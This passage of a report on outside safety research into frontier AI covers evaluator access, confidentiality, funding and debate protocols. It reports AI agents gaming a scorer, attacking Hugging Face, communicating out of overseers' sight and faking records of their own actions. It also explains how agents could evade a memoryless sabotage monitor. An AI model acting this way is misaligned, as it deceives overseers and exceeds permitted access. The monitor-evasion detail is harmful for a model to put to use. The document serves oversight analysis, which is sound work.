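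Even researchers who test the deployed model have to infer how it will behave in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative outside the test settings. Researchers who test a substitute also have to infer how the deployed model will behave from how the substitute does.

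Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. This makes open models useful for studying what AI can do. If an open model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a closed model of the same age probably can too, so people who want to know what attackers will soon be able to do can start with the open model.

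But the estimate does not measure differences in safeguards. Two models could score the same on every benchmark while one runs behind classifiers and account checks and the other runs on a user's own computer after someone has trained away its refusals. Waiting four months would not make the open model a better guide to the closed model's classifiers, because the open model has none. A lag in capability is also weak evidence of whether two models tend to deceive people, since that may depend on how each developer rewarded its model.

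### Two investigations from the inside

METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic shows how much an answer can change with deeper access. METR spent several months studying how far AI was speeding up the company's development of new models, and the result appeared in autumn 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

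Someone who had only the public models could have argued that progress made a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. According to Mowshowitz, the data on unreleased models rule that out. The data also surprised the investigators, who had not expected a substantial acceleration. This matters for safety cases because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders might have accepted an argument that the company was still below the threshold.

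The access did not make the finding precise. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 30% faster than before, and the share due to AI is still a judgement about what would have happened without it, which logs cannot show.

Researchers from METR and Redwood had less time at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned for two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their account on incomplete evidence.

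They also had more to read than they could manage. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read fewer than 900 transcripts at ten minutes each. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, complaining that the agents' output was often overconfident or lacked key details. A developer that hands over a large archive should allow enough time to search it and provide someone who knows what is in it.

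### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to be careful with model versions that lack safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some of these evaluations deliberately lower safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of test settings, controls and the models' growing capabilities. Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer but later resumed them.

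A halt was reasonable while the company worked out how to contain the tests. But it can leave a gap in a safety case, because any model the developer finishes in the meantime lacks outside evidence about its cyber capabilities. A case that relies on such evidence should specify what the developer will do during a halt, such as delay the model or limit it to uses that do not depend on the missing result.

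According to Reuters, AI companies also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion in October included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make evaluators harder to find when few people have the necessary expertise. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would have to staff two separate teams. Observers might also make employees less willing to mention a problem.

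Researchers reply that the information companies keep secret is often the evidence needed to assess safety. A person with experience of these negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a rival would like to see the rewards used in training, but an evaluator needs them to check the claim that training did not reward subversion.

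*Beyond Release* acknowledges that developers have to vet applicants for access carefully, but warns that selecting them by priority areas of expertise may miss unforeseen contributions. Selecting this way could easily exclude the specialists from other fields whom UK AISI wants to attract. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists how each form of access affects theft and misuse as a research question, so in 2024 there was little evidence either way.

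The security argument for refusing access is strongest for the weights, because a developer cannot recover them once someone has copied them. It is weaker for supervised experiments on the developer's own computers. Raw reasoning traces fall in between, since a competitor could train a model on a large collection of them but would gain little from a few hundred.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as staff. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

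Anthropic was the first to give an outside evaluator employee-level access to its models. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had started to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Only METR has this level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and that organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews.

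OpenAI's agreements followed in November and differ considerably from one another. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them in detail.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, and conversations with staff as if with colleagues | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
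| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, intervention records and flagged behaviour | Substantive conversations only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is told |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Checkpoints (saved copies of a model), records and monitoring data from the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
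| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the ones who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

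Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, argues that embedded auditing will fail if auditors are simply doing a specific job. But a specific job may be enough when the gap has already been identified. Transluce wants to know how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, and it can start with the tests, the transcripts and a few models. Korbak's objection is much stronger when auditors are looking for gaps that nobody has identified, because the company cannot select the relevant records in advance.

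It also applies to Apollo's claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Records that OpenAI selects can support the claim that those records contain no subversion. An employee might mention an internal tool that the monitors do not cover, but an assessor who never meets that employee may not think to ask about it.

An assessor also cannot rely on small samples. Suppose a million records of internal use contain ten attempts at subversion. A random sample of 10,000 records has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. METR's agreement allows it to search repeatedly within its chosen training run. This should work better than random sampling if subversion leaves recognisable signs, but METR would still have to decide what to search for.

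The evaluators could also help researchers who have no such access. A psychologist who finds that people miss a certain kind of error in current models could ask an embedded team to look for it in an unreleased one. The company would not have to admit another outsider, and the psychologist would learn whether the result applied beyond public models.

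## Handling confidential information, publication and independence

Researchers with closer access to a company's systems learn more of what the company wants to keep private. Even before anyone has access, a precise description of a gap can show attackers where a safeguard is weak, or show rivals how a developer trains its models. If the gap concerns biological weapons, the description may be hazardous. A vague description avoids these risks but attracts work that does not address the gap.

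### One gap at three levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer's safety case relies on a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and flags sabotage. The monitor reads 50 actions at a time and keeps no memory between batches. An agent might need ten actions to plant a flaw in the company's code, each harmless-looking on its own. If the agent took 100 other actions between each of these and the next, no two of the ten would appear in the same batch. The developer could describe this gap in three ways.

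| What the developer shares | What it gives away | What it costs the solver |
|---|---|---|
| In public: "How well do monitors detect sabotage that takes many steps?" | Almost nothing | Possibly the whole project, if the solver studies a different weakness |
| In public: the monitor sees a task in separate pieces and has no memory | The type of weakness, but not the batch size | Extra experiments, and doubt about whether the result fits the real monitor |
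| In confidence: the monitor itself, and records of sabotage it missed | Little, unless somebody leaks it | Freedom to publish, and to let others check the data |

A researcher given the vague question could spend six months improving a monitor that reads the whole record at once, which does not have this weakness. The middle version describes the right problem but omits the batch size, so the solver would have to guess it. Testing five sizes between 20 and 500 actions would take five times as many runs as testing only the real one.

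Publishing a gap raises concerns about AI systems reading it, as well as people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents read the paper behind ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks they were working on before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the agents put a lot of work into getting round one. An agent that read about a monitor with no memory might likewise space out its actions to avoid detection.

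For most gaps, a developer should probably publish the middle version and give the details only to the researchers it selects. But someone who would have recognised the problem from the full description may then never apply.

Applicants also have secrets, since a rival team could take a good idea. When applicants to the Alignment Project asked questions, UK AISI published general answers that left out the details of their projects. A developer could handle questions about a sensitive gap in the same way.

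### Confidentiality terms and what they can hide

In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a researcher promises not to reveal what a company shares. Some agreements also let the company review the researcher's report before publication. The review gives the company a chance to catch errors and remove secrets, but also to weaken or block a finding it dislikes.

METR (2025) worked under such an agreement when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could make it dangerous, and METR suggested 17 improvements to the tests. The NDA required METR to share its post with OpenAI "for review and approval". METR says it did not change its conclusions after the review but removed one reference at OpenAI's request. The reference was to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers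 drafts confidential.

The deleted reference concerned METR's request for clear criteria for the "High" capability threshold. This was the only one of METR's six urgent recommendations that it judged just partly addressed. OpenAI later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. If a safety case claims that a model is below a threshold, reviewers need to know what the threshold is. The deleted reference therefore concerned a real gap, though readers cannot judge how much the missing comparison would have told them.

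METR's decision to publish its own account was useful even with the deletion. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, whereas METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is small, and OpenAI may have counted the one that METR considered partly addressed. Without METR's post, though, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's figure.

A company's right to approve reports before publication can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten outside teams test a safeguard and it fails three of the tests. If the company approves the seven favourable reports at once and is still reviewing the other three a year later, the public sees seven successes out of seven. To prevent this, the company could publicly list each study when it begins, with the researchers' names and a due date, so that readers can tell which reports are missing.

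eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers allegations of this sort about OpenAI's own research. According to some experts and insiders, who spoke anonymously to WIRED, the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. These are allegations about in-house economics, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats outside safety researchers. But an approval clause gives any company the same choice over an outsider's findings.

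A narrower clause would address most of companies' legitimate concerns. It could give the company 30 days to remove specified material, such as trade secrets, personal data and working attacks. The researcher would keep control of the conclusions and could always disclose that material had been removed. If they disagreed about a passage, an outside adjudicator who had signed the same NDA could decide.

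Delaying a report gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. This works well for ordinary software, where a fix usually exists. But a weakness in a model may have no known fix, and a promise to publish "once the problem is resolved" could then delay the report for years. The parties should therefore agree on a publication date at the start.

They should also make sure that the people who decide on the safety case see the result immediately, even if the public has to wait. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. METR's public account appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. By then nobody could reverse the release. OpenAI had described the review in its own report on the model, so the public already had some information, and the approval process may not have caused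 the delay.

Sponsors of bounties often vet entrants and make them sign an NDA. Under the rules of OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties, the NDA covered all prompts, answers and findings. Such an agreement keeps a working jailbreak away from people who might misuse it, but it also stops contestants from announcing their own successes, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to say whether anyone won. A sponsor could protect the method just as well while letting winners disclose that they won and on which model.

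A government institute can act as an intermediary. A company might show the institute its monitor in confidence, and the institute could then publish the middle version of the question without naming the company. Only a few officials would learn the trade secret, and attackers would not know whose monitor to target. But an institute that depends on companies for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. It may also withhold results for national security reasons, and solvers would be one step further from the people who know how the monitor works.

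UK AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that it would decide on any publication restrictions project by project, based on the type of work and the source of funding. It advised them to clarify any requirements with the funder before sharing results. Ordinary grant rules would generally apply, but projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. Two researchers with similar projects could therefore have different freedom to publish if their funders differ. As with milestones, applicants should settle this with their research sponsor before they receive the funding agreement.

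The intellectual property terms are clearer. Researchers own what they produce but grant the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. A developer might therefore be able to use a result in a safety case without negotiating with the researcher.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's report on the attack, published on 26 August 2026, shows how several of these terms work together. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, because some of their tasks had accidentally been made impossible.

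On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help.

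According to The Decoder, METR had wanted future investigations to go further, with independent researchers tracing misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and judging whether the developer's countermeasures would address them. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. On that view, the August report was a reasonable first stage. It still lacked the analysis of causes and countermeasures that a safety case for the next training run would need most.

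#### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When METR asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, many of which were fragments of files. The full set arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

METR checked how much was still missing by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It found only a minority of those agents in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied a much fuller set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and most of the others to a particular agent. Outside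 researchers who receive selected records could ask for a second source to check them against.

The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some records of their own actions. An agent could make a command appear to return output it had not produced. METR found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, the fakes are a defeater for any safety case that treats transcripts as a reliable record, and a report based on the first 285 or so would have missed them.

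METR could not question the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset, but it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The AI agents that did most of METR's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR admits it would have struggled to tell if the model's analysis was deceptive. A model from another developer would have been a better check, but giving it the transcripts might have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could have avoided that risk, but it would have been less capable.

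#### Who could edit the report

METR could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

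Other redactions prevent readers from checking the reasoning. METR calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity had gone missing when their computing environments reset. It considered this too high and settled on 3–4%, but its reasons for considering it too high are redacted. Not much depends on this figure, but if an error rate in a safety case were lowered for redacted reasons, readers would have to accept the lower number on trust.

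METR negotiated a useful protection against worse redactions. It states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion that METR could not describe, METR could have changed that statement to warn readers. However, the statement covers only what METR found, so it would still be true if the most important evidence had been outside the agreed dates. The limits on scope therefore matter more here than the redactions.

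OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR submitted its first draft on 1 August and published 25 days later. OpenAI was reviewing drafts for about ten of those days, and much of the rest went on new data and analysis, so the delay did more good than harm in this case.

OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report and drew on the investigation for its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before both appeared on the same day. METR therefore could not have told readers where the two accounts disagreed.

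METR wrote with unusual frankness that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. No contract can remove the pressure to protect these relationships as long as companies choose whom to invite. That pressure would be weaker if a regulator appointed the investigators, or if companies committed in advance to an investigation after any incident above a set severity.

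The report is more independent on some claims than on others. METR checked the number of agents and messages against data that it had tested for completeness, so those findings are fairly strong. The report offers almost no support for claims that the incident was isolated or that OpenAI has fixed its cause, because METR had agreed not to investigate either.

### Legal protection for researchers

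Researchers who test a public model without the company's help don't have to submit drafts for its approval, but the company could close their accounts or even sue them. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which some safety research requires.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. They also wanted protection against account suspensions, because a researcher who loses access partway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues. They considered companies' own access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because those programmes lacked independence.

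Some companies already protected security research at the time, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. This gives little assurance to a researcher about to publish a result that embarrasses the company. An independent panel could make the decision instead, ideally before the research starts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up permanent bounties, which permit researchers to attack certain safeguards within set rules. These bounties probably wouldn't cover a study of whether a model deceives its users. Researchers who work outside a bounty should check the current terms of service and get written permission for anything those terms appear to forbid.

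Any such promise binds only the company that makes it. If a researcher tests an agent on a hacking task and the agent breaks into somebody else's server, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer can agree not to sue, but the server's owner could still sue and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Researchers who study agents with internet access therefore need secure test environments as well as legal protection.

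### When companies pay

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. Credits give a researcher less reason to please a company than a fee would, since they cannot pay anyone's salary. But METR still depended on OpenAI, because it could not have searched so many transcripts in six days without the credits. At METR's request, OpenAI also raised the limit on METR's use of the models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute.

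A company can put more distance between itself and researchers by paying into a shared fund. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough to cover about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not "influence the existing process" of selection.

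The programme's rules allow funders some influence. UK AISI wrote in its guidance for the first round that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria".

These statements are compatible. UK AISI wrote the guidance in July 2025, before OpenAI joined the coalition, and the guidance permitted funders to score applications but does not show that any did. The timing supports OpenAI's account, since UK AISI had planned to finish its assessments in November and announced OpenAI's contribution in February, together with the awards. UK AISI's description of how it chose the winners mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board but no separate scoring by funders.

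But the documents do not establish that companies had no influence. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, so the permission to score applied to them throughout the first round. The documents do not show whether they used it. OpenAI could also have chosen which of the approved projects to pay for without changing the selection process. It did not say in its announcement whether it did so, or whether researchers it funded face any limits on publication.

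Influence can also come from the people who set a programme's priorities. UK AISI lists several expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, well before the company contributed to the project. Advising on priorities is different from choosing projects, and a fund that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies would lose much of the available expertise. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest during assessment.

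The institute could settle most of these doubts by publishing a short table showing, for each project, which funder paid, whether any company scored the application, who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, and what restrictions applied to publication. The table would reveal no trade secrets, and it would let outsiders check whether projects that might embarrass a company did worse when that company scored the application.

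## Checking whether the outside work closed the gap

An outside researcher can deliver everything a contract asked for and still leave the safety case as weak as it was. An organisation can check for this by asking four questions about a result:

1. Does it answer the question that the organisation posed?
2. Does it hold for the model that the developer has deployed?
3. Does it survive review by someone who did not fund it?
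4. Does the safety case change because of it?

Outside work can easily end up answering a different question from the one asked. Suppose the psychologist reports that a vote among three judges halves the error rate, but she measured this on ordinary subclaims. The original question was about subclaims that a debater picks to mislead the judge, so she has not answered it. Whoever checks the result should reread the original question first, because a well-written paper makes the question it answers seem like the obvious one to ask.

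The hardest thing to establish is often whether a result holds for the deployed model, even for people who test that model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. To find out whether models could recognise the tests, the researchers showed them records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and records of similar everyday tasks run through the test software. The models did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

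This is good evidence that the software does not reveal that the model is being tested. It is weaker evidence about the sabotage scenarios, because the comparison used everyday tasks and a model could hide its suspicions by misclassifying records. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might commit sabotage only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

Independent review is scarce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of frontier safety cases, reports that none of the research it lists on alignment safety cases, including the debate sketch, has had formal peer review, probably because the field works to short deadlines. Informal review can also be good, as the comments on the debate sketch were. But a sponsor who paid for a result and a developer waiting to start a training run both hope the result is right, so at least one reviewer should have no stake in the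 answer.

A result can pass all these checks without changing a safety case, perhaps because the developer has dropped the approach. Work that shows a safeguard fails also succeeds if the developer removes the claim from its safety case or delays the model. Funders usually don't track whether the work led to such changes. The AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund recipients for progress updates against "financial and non-financial performance metrics", and a project could meet every such metric without affecting anyone's safety case.

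### When evidence expires

Evidence about a model stops applying when the developer changes what was tested. An extra tool, a different classifier or a longer time limit for an agent may matter as much as new weights. Anthropic's bounty contestants attacked several of its classifier designs, and their failure to break one design is weak evidence that the next is secure.

Some evidence goes out of date even though its subject stays the same. The error rate the psychologist measured for human judges will be too low once a debater learns better ways to mislead them, even if the judges are no worse. A theorem about debate, by contrast, remains true when the company retrains its agent, but the company has to show again that the agent meets the theorem's conditions.

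For each piece of evidence, a developer could list the changes that would invalidate it and specify a small test to run after any such change. For example, about 1,000 new rulings would usually be enough to notice that judges' error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, whereas the original comparison of two ways of judging needed 9,400. A grant that ends when the paper is published will not pay for the repeat test, so the agreement should require researchers to hand over the code and materials that the developer's staff would need to run it.

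Buhl and colleagues build renewal into the debate case by having the company train the agent throughout its use. This protects the company only if the agent cannot do much damage between updates. To check this, they multiply the most damage one decision could do by the delay before retraining, and compare the product with everything at stake. If one bad decision could cost $10,000 and the agent makes 1,000 decisions between updates, the company risks up to $10 million between updates. Outside evidence about how quickly retraining corrects an error would directly affect this estimate.

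### Obfuscated arguments: a proof, an error and a better proof

Of the gaps in the debate sketch, obfuscated arguments have seen the clearest progress. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every question in it, earns at least a small guaranteed reward whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to roughly that small amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover gets right, so a prover does better by being honest.

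They then derive a result about training. If training reaches the kind of equilibrium they study, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. All but a fraction of the questions must have stable arguments, and the prover must be able to answer every part of the argument on all but the same fraction. With *d* levels of debate, that fraction is:

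ε ÷ ρ^(*d*+1)

For a ρ of 4 and five levels, the divisor is 4,096. To keep errors below 5%, the developer would set ε at 1%, and each condition could then fail on only about one question in 410,000. For the 0.1% error rate used earlier to illustrate sabotage, the limit would be one in 20 million. Training must also end with neither side able to gain more than a similarly tiny reward by changing strategy. Nobody could confirm such figures by sampling questions, since even the looser limit would take more than a million questions with no failures. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so debate might work well without them, but the developer would need evidence other than the theorem to show that it does.

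The estimator could also need a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its computing needs as comparable to the prover's, meaning that they grow at a moderate rate with the length of the question. With ten subclaims per step and the figures above, their formula puts the estimator's size at more than 10²² calls to the prover, before allowing for the length of the question and a constant that the formula omits. This is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem does not show that it would.

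#### Who found the mistake

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. The corrected version, dated 23 July 2026, limits only how often each subclaim is wrong when considered alone and allows mistakes to coincide in any pattern.

Mistakes are much more likely to overturn a conclusion if they cluster than if they are independent. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find a drug effective and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that mistakes overturn the majority is about one in 5,000 if they are independent, but about 39% if they cluster in the worst possible way. An argument has to withstand this worst-case clustering to count as stable.

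Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error that broke the original proof: Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin. The other three wrote the original while working at Google DeepMind and the UK institute, and the sketch relied on its result. University researchers found the error in the insiders' work, which is a strong argument for outside review.

It is weaker evidence for grant rounds. The paper credits Li's support to a Coefficient Giving grant held by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Xun's to an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. It does not mention the Alignment Project, which opened after the paper's first version appeared.

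#### A simpler protocol and its limits

In October 2026, four of the six authors published an improvement in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The paper replaces the estimator with a challenger who does not need to assign probabilities. The prover breaks up a claim and says which subclaims are true. The challenger then checks how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. If the number of mistakes needed to overturn it is too small, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to the ones that matter most, and the debate continues there.

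For example, a prover might claim that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption and mark 66 of them as supporting it. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 marks are wrong, so a randomly chosen mark has about a one in four chance of being wrong. The challenger doesn't need to know which marks are wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover. If the prover marks only 50 papers, one mistake would reverse the majority, and the challenger wins by pointing this out. The prime-number trick fails in the same way, because its ten intervals give it a ρ of 10, which a limit of 4 would rule out.

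The new guarantee is stronger because it applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only on average. In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. By October, four of them had a protocol that handled the same class of problems without one. A safety case that treated the July belief as settled would have been out of date within three months.

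Li and colleagues also prove a limit. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, one run may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. A 95% chance would take about 3,070 runs, each ending in a human ruling. If every step of an argument is that sensitive, any protocol that uses people only to answer questions needs at least about 920 rulings to be right 95% of the time. Shallower debates need far fewer runs, about 47 with two levels.

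This largely answers a question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open, whether debate needs stable arguments. It does for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box. Funders now have a good reason to reject proposals for black-box protocols that try to avoid this requirement, and to prefer proposals to find stable arguments for real research questions or to use some knowledge of how people judge.

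Experiments lag behind the theory. Li and colleagues cite no experiments on prover-estimator debate. The studies they cite, mostly from 2023 and 2024, offer some evidence that simpler forms of debate help weak judges check the work of other models. According to Buhl and colleagues, as of May 2025 debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this improvement had not carried over to settings where debaters and judges knew much the same things. A company's research agent is closer to the second setting if the company's staff can read the same files and papers as the agent. The theory does well at answering the question and surviving review, but nobody can yet say whether it holds for a deployed model, and the only safety case it could change is hypothetical.

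### The judges are still assumed to be right

Neither protocol deals with systematic human error. In the new protocol, the prover wins the last round if its answer matches the human ruling, so "correct" means the answer that people would give. The theorems show that debate can recover what human judges would conclude if they checked everything, but that conclusion could still be false.

A dishonest challenger could exploit the questions that people judge incorrectly. A debate with ten subclaims per step and five levels can end at any of 100,000 small questions. If people are wrong about 1% of them, the challenger can steer toward any of 1,000 questions on which an honest prover would lose. Picking subclaims at random would reduce the danger, but nothing forces a dishonest challenger to do so.

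Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed this problem as open in July 2026 and referred readers to Irving's 2025 post. They also listed the related problem that debaters might hide information in how they word subclaims. The October paper contributes indirectly by showing that some further progress would require a better model of human judgment than a black box. This result is a reason to fund cognitive scientists, but it doesn't identify what they should study.

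As for exploration guarantees, the new theorems leave the problem where the sketch left it, because they do not show that training reaches equilibrium.

### How well did the awards match the gaps?

The Alignment Project's 60 awards are the best opportunity to measure how well a grant round matches researchers to gaps, because the AI Security Institute had published its problems beforehand. The institute's announcement links to a full list of winners. Published descriptions of seven awards give a first impression. The institute describes three, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) and the Toulouse School of Economics's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describe one each.

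An award addresses a named gap if its stated subject is a specific problem that the institute has described in a safety case sketch, a problem list or a report on its own tests. If it doesn't, it belongs to a listed field if it uses the methods of a discipline for which the agenda has questions, such as learning theory or game theory. The economics of incentives counts as game theory, and research on how training behaves counts as learning theory. All other awards are classed as neither.

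| Award | Stated subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Named gap |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences, Stanford | What data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Listed field |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment, Stanford | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Listed field |
| Precision optimisation, Stanford | Making the outcome of training more predictable | Listed field |
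| Mechanism and information design, Yale and MIT | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Listed field |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions, Toulouse and Northwestern | Misalignment, robustness and trust | Listed field |
| Scientist AI, LawZero | A system that is safe by design | Neither |

Of the seven awards, one addresses a named gap, five belong to a listed field and one does neither. Two of these classifications are close calls. The work on honest preferences is related to the gap about human judges, and the work on predictable training is related to the claim that training has reached equilibrium. Counting both as addressing named gaps would raise the total from one to three. The sample is small, and the institute and the universities chose what to publicise, so the other 53 awards could look quite different.

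The ELLIS Institute announced its award on 10 February 2026, so the first news of a winner came 195 days after the fund's launch, not 204.

#### The three projects the institute chose to show

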